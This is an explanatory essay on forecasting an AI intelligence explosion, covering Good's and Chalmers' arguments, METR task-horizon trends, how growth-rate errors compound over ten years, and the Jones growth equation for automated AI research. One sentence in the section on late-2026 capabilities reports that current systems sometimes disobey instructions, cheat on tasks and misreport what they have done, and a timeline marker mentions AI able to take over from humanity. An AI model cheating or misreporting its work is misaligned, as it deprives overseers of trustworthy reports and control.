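# AI acceleration, ten-year forecasts and the case for epistemic humility about an intelligence explosion

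## What an intelligence explosion is and what forecasts of it predict

A forecast made in late 2026 about the world of 2036 depends largely on artificial intelligence (AI), and particularly on whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If they come to do nearly all of it, each improved system could hasten the next, and several years of progress might fit into a few months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Nobody has observed one, and experts disagree on whether it can happen. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion before 2036 will describe that year very differently from someone who rules it out, and someone who is unsure has to consider both descriptions.

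### Good's argument and the definition of 2026

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any human could. Good inferred that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that humans would never need to invent anything again.

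One step in this is tacit, namely that the act of design repeats. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord spells it out. A first AI system builds a second and the second builds a third, as Ord (2026) puts it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and because each is better at intellectual work in general, each should also be better at AI research. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier turned the whole argument into premises that a critic could accept or deny one at a time. In the version that Chalmers (2010) gives in *The Singularity*, they run roughly as follows:

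1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers qualifies each line with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to build such systems, or deliberate prevention. Good's reasoning supports the third line, but the first needs a separate argument. The list also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems. Chalmers makes this assumption for simplicity and admits it is open to question.

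Good's argument doesn't specify how fast machines improve, so Chalmers had to stipulate that "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Every step of the argument would still hold if each machine took twenty years to design its successor. The argument would also hold if the gains shrank. If the first successor scores 10 points higher on some scale, the next 5 points higher, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

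For this reason, Chalmers treats the speed explosion as a separate idea. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time, and the designers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the process well short of infinite speed. But each cycle in the example is shorter than the last, a feature that Good's argument leaves out. Either kind of explosion could in principle happen without the other.

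*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. It contrasts this with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

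Good's conception requires a machine superior to every human at everything. Chan and colleagues' requires AI systems that are good at one occupation, AI research, and that developers can run in very large numbers. The process they describe is driven by AI research automation, the use of AI systems for work that improves AI systems. They describe a pace of progress, whereas Good described a level of intelligence. Good also thought the outcome was beyond question, while Chan and colleagues claim only that preliminary evidence suggests it is possible.

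An event could therefore meet one description but not the other. If AI made five years of progress in six months and then stalled while still worse than people at handling physical objects, that would meet the 2026 definition but not Good's. A machine superior to every human would be Good's ultraintelligent machine even if each of its successors took a decade to develop and years of progress were never compressed into months.

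Most of the current debate is about an even narrower event, the software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive the acceleration while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on it because a developer can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas improving hardware takes longer because it requires factories and construction.

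### Four things a forecast may be about

Public argument about "when AI will take off" often conflates when AI will reach some level of capability, how fast things will change after that, whether AI progress speeds up further progress, and what state the wider world will be in. A person can know a lot about any one of these and almost nothing about the others.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. A common reference point is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines*, written for the research group Forethought, Ord offers some alternative markers: AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over from humanity if its goals were at odds with ours. An engineer who has watched AI systems finish longer and longer programming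 jobs might be nearly certain that they will manage month-long projects by 2030, without having any opinion on what research would look like a year later or who would own the systems.

Takeoff is the rise in AI capability once AI does most AI research, and people disagree about how fast it would be. A person can be confident about its speed but unsure when it will start, as Chalmers was in 2010. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. Yet given human-level AI, he thought it natural to expect the next step within decades and not unreasonable to expect it within years.

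AI could speed up research a great deal without making progress compound. If AI systems took over all the research at a company and made it five times faster, a year's worth of advances would arrive about every ten weeks, but the pace might then stay constant. Chan and colleagues would not call this a software intelligence explosion, because their definition requires acceleration that sustains itself without growth in human labour or computing power. Feedback alone doesn't prove there is an explosion either, since better chips have long powered the tools used to design better chips without causing one. Someone who is convinced that new ideas in AI get harder to find faster than automated researchers multiply can rule out compounding progress and still not know whether full automation will come in 2029 or 2059.

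The state of the wider world depends on more than AI. Ord expects that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, governments, companies and technologies would be roughly the same as today's. By 2035, he thinks the leading AI firms may have changed after a financial bust, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may have reached double digits. Some features of 2036 are easy to predict without any view of AI. Barring a catastrophe, for example, a pensions official can closely estimate how many people will be over 65, because they are all alive now.

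Good is the opposite case. On organism.earth's page of his quotations, he judges it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, and adds that it would transform society in "an unimaginable way". He was fairly confident of the date and more confident of the explosion, but claimed no knowledge of the society that would follow. His date was wrong, since the century ended without such a machine, but that doesn't make his argument about design stronger or weaker.

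### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of an uncertain date is a probability distribution. It divides 100% among the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives the following chances for the arrival of transformative AI.

| Period | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
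|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 15% | 32% |
| 2030 | 11% | 43% |
| 2031 | 8% | 51% |
| 2032–2036 | 22% (at most 6% in any one year) | 73% |
| 2037–2046 | 12% | 85% |
| 2047–2066 | 8% | 93% |
| Later or never | 7% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2029, but this forecaster sees only a 32% chance that the event will happen by the end of that year. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2031. The 80% interval runs from 2028 to the late 2050s, leaving a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

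A distribution of this form is skewed to the right, with much of the probability in a few early years and the rest tapering off over decades. This shape is natural for an event that has not happened yet, since it cannot happen before now but could happen at any later time. A single number summarizes such a distribution poorly. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, published a distribution with its peak in 2028, only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and a median of 2030. Ord complains that the public interprets any named year as a deadline.

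He also suspects that a good part of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one reader of the table could report about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI within three years, while another could report a better than one-in-four chance that it will not arrive by the end of 2036. They may think they disagree, even though both have read the forecast correctly.

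A probability distribution over dates doesn't cover takeoff or compounding, which need separate probabilities. Someone might put the chance of near-complete AI research automation by 2035 at 60% and, if that happens, the chance that progress would compound into an explosion before 2036 at 30%. The chance of an explosion by that route is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. A colleague who accepts the 60% but puts the chance of compounding at 80% would get 48%. They disagree only about how likely compounding is, so arguing about timelines would not reveal their disagreement.

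### Thresholds without sharp edges

All this assumes that we can tell whether the event has happened. The most popular threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed test for it, and some commentators conclude that the term is useless. Ord replies with an analogy about hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. They plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and take photographs from above it. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens, and they cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but hours later they all agree that they are above it. They were right to bring the rope, and the concept of a cloud was useful for planning on the ground even though it worked poorly in the haze.

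By that account, the term "AGI" has become less useful as AI has improved. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that AI already qualified as AGI; Ord uses a somewhat stricter standard and grants that the matter is debatable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he left users to decide whether this model met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

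Vagueness about what counts as crossing a threshold affects narrow forecasts more than wide ones. If people would argue for three years over whether AI had crossed it, a forecast with an 80% interval of thirty years would be barely affected, but a flat prediction of "2027" would be impossible to score. Differences in wording matter more than this vagueness. Surveys and forecasters have variously asked when AI could replace humans in 99% of remote jobs, when it will equal top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than workers. These are different events, and two forecasts may differ only because they are about different ones. The intelligence explosion is also loosely defined, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise operational definition remains future work.

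As of late November 2026, AI systems can carry out long pieces of work on a computer with little help, though unreliably. According to InfoQ (2026), GPT-6 Astra operates ordinary software through the screen to fill in forms, update customer records, analyse data, and install and test programs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists with the vendors' own scores. OpenAI says its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 84.5% on a 99-question medicinal chemistry test that OpenAI wrote, compared with 58.2% for its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol (FORSMILE, *今週のAIニュース9選*, 2026). In AI research, Chan and colleagues find that the best systems complete tasks that take human experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023, and that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. The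 same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

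## How compounding growth limits ten-year forecasts

According to Chan and colleagues' figures, AI can complete research tasks roughly a thousand times longer than it could in 2023. Growth like this compounds, with each year multiplying the level reached the year before, so a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error in the level forecast for 2036.

### Rate errors and yearly shocks

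Suppose that some quantity A, such as the length of task AI can handle, grows at a constant proportional rate g. Then after t years

A(t) = A₀·exp(gt), or equivalently ln A(t) = ln A₀ + gt.

A forecaster who uses a growth rate of g + ε when the true rate is g gets ln A wrong by εt after t years, and A itself wrong by a factor of exp(εt). If the true rate is 0.30 a year and the forecaster uses 0.35, the forecast is 5% too high after one year, 65% too high after ten and about 4.5 times the true level after thirty.

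Random yearly shocks accumulate more slowly than an error in the estimated growth rate. Suppose growth in each year is g plus a random disturbance with standard deviation σ, independent of the disturbances in other years. The variances of independent disturbances add, so after t years their sum has variance σ²t and standard deviation σ√t. This grows more slowly than t because good years partly cancel bad ones, whereas an error in g has the same sign every year and accumulates in proportion to t.

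If the forecaster's uncertainty about g has standard deviation τ, the total variance of ln A is τ²t² + σ²t. The first term overtakes the second at t = σ²/τ², which is four years if τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. At one year, the shocks contribute a standard deviation of 0.2 and uncertainty about g contributes 0.1, but at ten years the shocks contribute 0.63 and uncertainty about g contributes 1.0.

Forecasters usually estimate the rate from past growth. An average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n, and substituting that for τ gives a crossover at t = n, so uncertainty about the rate dominates once a forecast covers more years than the record. For a trend that begins in 2024, a forecast reaches that point in less than three years. This result assumes that the rate stays constant. If the rate rises, as in some models of automated AI research, forecasts spread out even faster.

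### Two trends from one set of measurements

The best-known measurements of such growth come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors defined the 50% task horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. The task horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024.

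In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In the notation above, the growth rates for the longest and shortest doubling times differ by ε ≈ 1.55 a year. If both rates stayed constant, the two trends would diverge as follows.

| Years ahead | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | Ratio between them |
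|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17-fold | 3.6-fold | 4.7 |
| 2 | 290-fold | 13-fold | 22 |
| 5 | 1.5 million-fold | 640-fold | 2,300 |
| 10 | 2.2 trillion-fold | 400,000-fold | 5.5 million |

This table illustrates sensitivity to the growth rate and is not a forecast of 2036. METR put the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Ten years of growth from there gives single tasks of about 1,000 working years on the slower trend and about six billion on the faster one. Nobody could time a person on a task of either length, and it is unclear what such a task would be. Independent yearly shocks could hardly produce a gap this wide, because they would have to throw the forecast off by a factor of about 135 in a typical year to leave a typical error of 5.5 million-fold after ten years.

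The same disagreement is much smaller in a forecast of dates. Five doublings would take the task horizon from 320 minutes to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take 15 months on the faster trend and 32 months on the slower one. Someone who picked the wrong trend would therefore misjudge when the horizon reaches a month by about a year and a half, but would misjudge the horizon in 2036 by a factor of millions.

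### How well anyone knows the rate

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the test. When METR revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although METR was measuring largely the same AI systems. Over ten years, that difference would compound to a factor of about 200. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

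In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the task horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The same analysis found that the choice of tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. An error of that size does less harm to a long forecast if it is the same for every model, because it moves every predicted date by one doubling time without changing the slope of the trend. The March mistake did change the slope, because it affected new models more than old ones.

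Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newest models fail too few of those tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. Anyone extending the trend to 2036 was therefore starting from the upper limit of what METR could measure.

On 20 November, METR published harder tests, using tasks that bear on AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI,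 and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A growth rate measured on programming tasks may therefore not apply to the parts of research that involve choosing what to work on.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's January estimates were 3.6 minutes for the later of two GPT-4 versions and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of that increase was in the range where difficulty hardly rises. Some of the fast recent growth may therefore come from the scale, and that part would not continue on longer tasks. In response to doubts about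 the shape of its curve, METR says that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no slowdown. That is a good reason to use an exponential, but it doesn't settle which one to use for the next ten years.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, accepts that task horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend, but still expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Its reason is that developers had been shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and that this share can't keep multiplying once it takes up a sizable part of their spending.

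### A steadier index and a possible change of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relays a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the task horizon at 80% success. On that rule, the index implies about three doublings a year, or one every four months, a rate between METR's two trends. Over ten years, the difference between 14 and 15 points a year adds up to 10 points, which is two doublings, or a factor of 4. A forecaster who trusted the index and expected its pace to hold would therefore face a much narrower range of outcomes than one choosing between doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

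Evidence from November suggests that the pace may have increased, at least inside one company. From August to October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range applies to a growth rate, the uncertainty compounds. If the old pace had been three doublings a year, the new one would be between 3.9 and 9, and the two ends of the range would differ by a factor of about 34 after one year.

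Researchers estimated that the use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the speed-up, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR also cautioned that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

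A faster rate is also hard to tell from a single jump. A jump adds a fixed amount to ln A once, whereas a higher rate adds an extra amount every year, so the two can look alike for months but lead to very different levels of A after ten years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone can be read as steady progress with one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule that reading out. Forecasters outside the company have less evidence for deciding between a jump and a new trend.

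Ordinary research work gives yet another growth rate. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the index suggests. If this gap stayed constant, it would set a forecast back by about five doublings. But Naam argues that it is widening, which would mean the index overstates the growth rate as well as the level.

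OpenAI's *Research acceleration* contains figures that partly support faster growth. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so at that modest level of reliability, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. The growth rate seems to depend on how much reliability the forecaster demands. The length of task agents can handle also depends on the type of work. METR (2026) found task horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks.

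### A century in a decade

Automating AI research could also fit more change into each calendar year. If progress ran ten times faster than today, a decade would bring as much change as a century at today's pace. A forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecaster still does better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that recent trends continue. A horizon that covers five years of change at today's pace would shrink to six months at ten times that pace.

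If change happens at k times the old pace, t calendar years contain kt years of ordinary change. In the formulas for error growth, a rate error then contributes εkt to the error in ln A, and shocks contribute σ√(kt). At ten times the old pace, a one-year forecast is therefore as uncertain as a ten-year forecast was before.

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stayed at their estimated levels and nothing else slowed it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it more likely than not that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of progress in technology as a whole in less than ten years.

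MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two growth rates. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that developers could run at a given level of ability rises about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run each one falls about tenfold and the computing power available grows about 2.5-fold. While AI does only a little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI systems collectively do as much research as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades, the growth in AI systems mostly determines how fast the total grows.

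MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. Discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another. Allowing for both, they conclude that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. A tenfold speed-up takes much more than ten times the effort because a century of 4% annual growth would already multiply research effort by 50. Fitting the same work into a tenth of the time takes roughly another factor of ten, for a total of about 500.

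In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing, AI does not accelerate its own improvement, and efficiency and computing power improve more slowly than today. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which in their model produces as much progress as more than three hundred years at current rates. A century of progress in a decade could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, provided that AI matches human researchers and then continues to multiply.

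Much research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. A drug trial takes months or years, however clever its design. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. They add that abundant AI labour would design far more informative experiments, and that fast progress in mathematics or computer science could raise the average even if medicine made no progress. But their allowance for physical limits is a guess. If more thinking at some point stops making up for scarce experiments, another thousandfold increase in thinking would add very little.

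If "a century of progress in a decade" describes an average across fields, that decade could bring several centuries of progress in mathematics and none in medicine. It would then look nothing like the twentieth century at ten times the speed.

### Whether foresight runs out with change or with time

The six-month figure assumes that a forecaster's skill declines with the amount of change, however long that change takes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a case in which this would be true, with all the developments of 1925–2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb in early 1927. A forecaster at the start of 1925 who could normally forecast five years ahead could forecast only to the middle of that year, well before either event.

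Real acceleration would be less uniform, because elections, construction and ageing would mostly continue at their usual pace. Suppose that half of a forecaster's squared error normally comes from technology and half from events that keep their usual pace, and that both halves accumulate at a steady rate. If technology alone speeds up tenfold, squared error accumulates 5.5 times as fast, and a five-year forecast horizon shrinks to about eleven months. For a question that technology barely affects, the horizon would remain nearly five years.

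Faster change also brings faster feedback. A forecaster could see in one year results that once took ten and, if people could absorb the information quickly enough, use them to correct the estimated growth rate. This would help someone who revises a forecast every month, but not someone who must settle now on a plan for 2036. But forecasters' experience comes from slower times, and the rules they learned then might fail at the new pace. In that case, even six months would be too far ahead to forecast reliably.

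There is little direct evidence about the assumption, because nobody has observed the same forecasters through a tenfold acceleration, but one forecast from 2026 shows how quickly expectations can change. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written with ten months of the year left, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour software tasks by year's end. Her new guess was a task horizon of over 100 hours. This is one person's view of one fast-moving measure, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of anything else.

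The amount of change in AI may also be a poor guide to how much society changes. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, about extreme events such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when told to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. The survey had only 18 participants, so its results are only suggestive.

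A forecaster in 2026 also has to guess how fast progress will be. If they consider today's pace and a pace ten times faster equally likely, they should expect either 10 or 100 years' worth of progress at today's pace by 2036. The average, 55 years' worth, matches neither case.

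## When automated AI research would speed itself up

Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, better software enlarges the automated workforce, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and slows if it doesn't. Most quantitative work on the software intelligence explosion compares these two effects using an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to model the growth of whole economies.

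### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A is software quality, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power. If the algorithms of 2025 match the performance of those of 2024 with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. E is effective research labour, the total research work done, counted in human researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software quality, which is easier to interpret:

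growth rate = E^λ / A^β.

Doubling the number of researchers, E, multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is positive, a field therefore slows down indefinitely unless it keeps adding researchers.

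While people do the research, hiring determines E. Under full automation, software quality determines it, and Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could work. If all progress makes AI cheaper to run, then doubling A lets developers run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers. If all progress instead makes AI more capable, the number of systems stays the same but each does more. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then also rises in proportion to A, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable". In both cases E = kA for some constant k, and substituting this into the first equation gives

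dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

The growth rate is now c·A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. It stays constant if r equals 1 and falls if r is below 1.

The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort, over a period of steady growth. Under full automation, each doubling of quality in turn doubles the research effort. If r is 1.2, a doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings of quality, which more than doubles the workforce, so the next round goes faster. If r is 0.8, each round adds too little labour for the next to keep pace.

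Papers define r differently. Below, it always means the ratio λ/β, but in Ord's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions it is the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ widely. For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives a ratio of 0.31 and an exponent of −0.65. At that ratio, research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology to keep technology growing steadily. An explosion in software therefore depends on software being much easier to improve than technology in general.

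### How long the acceleration would take

Chan and colleagues work through one case using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are estimates averaged over three subfields of AI. The difference between them is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine for simplicity, giving a total of about 17 months.

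This calculation is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out any jump at the start. It begins at the pace that leading AI companies now achieve with thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that AI systems read and write) a day. If a day's research takes 500,000 tokens, that is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

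The result is much less secure when λ and β are close together. Write d for λ − β, g for the growth rate at the start and G for the growth rate at a later time t. Since G is proportional to A^d, and A grows at the rate G, G itself grows at the rate d·G. This means dG/dt = d·G², and the solution is

1/G = 1/g − d·t.

If d is positive, the right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/(d·g), and growth becomes infinite. The doubling time, ln 2/G, shrinks by the same amount every month. With d = 0.39, that amount is 0.27 months, so a doubling time that starts at 4.5 months reaches zero after about 1.4 years.

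That is a slightly faster start than in the worked case, where the doubling time starts at 5.1 months and the first doubling takes 4.5 months because growth speeds up along the way. Growth in that case reaches ten times its original pace after 17 months and becomes infinite two months later. The table below uses the faster start, with g = 1.85 a year, and gives the pace of progress as a multiple of the pace at full automation.

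| d | r, if β = 1 | Growth becomes infinite | Pace after 1 year | Pace after 5 years | Pace after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | after 1.4 years | 3.6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | after 5.4 years | 1.2 | 13 | – |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | after 10.8 years | 1.1 | 1.9 | 13 |
| 0 | 1.00 | never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.10 | 0.90 | never | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The last four rows would be hard to tell apart in noisy data after one year, but after ten years they range from a third of the original pace to infinite growth. An error in d can move a date in the third column by decades or remove it altogether. An error in g is less serious, because it only stretches or shrinks the timetable. If software quality took nine months to double instead of 4.5, every date in that column would be twice as far away.

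Even a perfect estimate of r would not settle the timing, because d = β(r − 1) also depends on β. The worked case's λ of 1.40 is a problem here because it is well above the usual maximum of 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, β would be 0.72, d would be 0.28, and growth would become infinite after 1.9 years instead of 1.4.

In the bottom row, the pace falls to about a third of its initial level in ten years, but software quality still improves roughly 35,000-fold over the decade, compared with about 100 million-fold at a constant pace. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out compounding acceleration, but not continued improvement.

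The equation produces infinite growth, but Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects that to happen. Many processes that start out exponential later level off in an S-shaped curve, and he thinks this one could too. If the ceiling were many orders of magnitude above today's level, the equation could still be useful, since it might hold over a huge range of capability, though only for a short time. Ord compares this with physics, where an infinity in a model often marks the point at which some omitted effect must take over.

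Using a power of A also matters because it excludes anything between steady exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite within a finite time. Ord gives the example of dA/dt = k·A·log A, in which progress keeps accelerating but A is finite at every date. This could happen if researchers helped one another a little, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. He considers this case narrow in equations of this type, but such growth becomes the norm once the model includes generation time, the time one round of feedback takes.

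### Where the estimates of r come from

The values in the worked case come from Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared the growth of research effort and software quality in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors). They had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume steady progress. They then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of λ and β fit the data.

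Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.727–2.094 for computer vision, 0.380–2.708 for reinforcement learning and 1.069–3.212 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The other two also include values below 1, so they are consistent with either accelerating or fading progress. All three intervals are far wider than the range from 0.90 to 1.39 in the table above.

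Ho and Whitfill also measured effort for language models using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and computing power at 1.3. Because research computing costs about twice as much as researchers, they gave it two-thirds of the weight. Combined effort then grew at about 1.15 a year and software quality at 1.1, which puts the central estimate of r just under 1, below the threshold. Measuring effort by the number of papers had given 1.89.

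Computer chess has better data on results, because the strength ratings of chess programs provide a series of measurements instead of one average. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess software at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The field with the best output data thus has one of the lowest estimates, which is some reason to distrust the higher ones. However, chess programs are very different from language models, and the chess estimate doesn't exclude 1 either.

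### Biases in both directions

Computing power grew quickly during the years that supplied the data, so some of the progress researchers credit to software may have come from larger computers or been possible only on them. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when they use little. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware would stay roughly fixed, so r would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest. If the computing power needed for experiments also limits progress, r overstates the feedback further. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add research computing to the equation as a second input. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest calculation of this kind, every estimate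 falls by two-thirds, to below 1.

Counting papers or authors could distort r in either direction, because ideas cross between fields. For instance, the residual connections in language models owe much to computer vision. Counting only language-model research would miss that work, while a broader count would include papers that never helped language models. Leaving researchers out distorts r only if their number grew at a different rate from those counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies, so including academia would raise estimates of r based on company data.

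Estimates of r also mostly measure how efficiently developers train AI, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it. Nobody knows whether a given amount of research improves both equally. Most estimates omit improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of software tools, and including these could raise the estimates.

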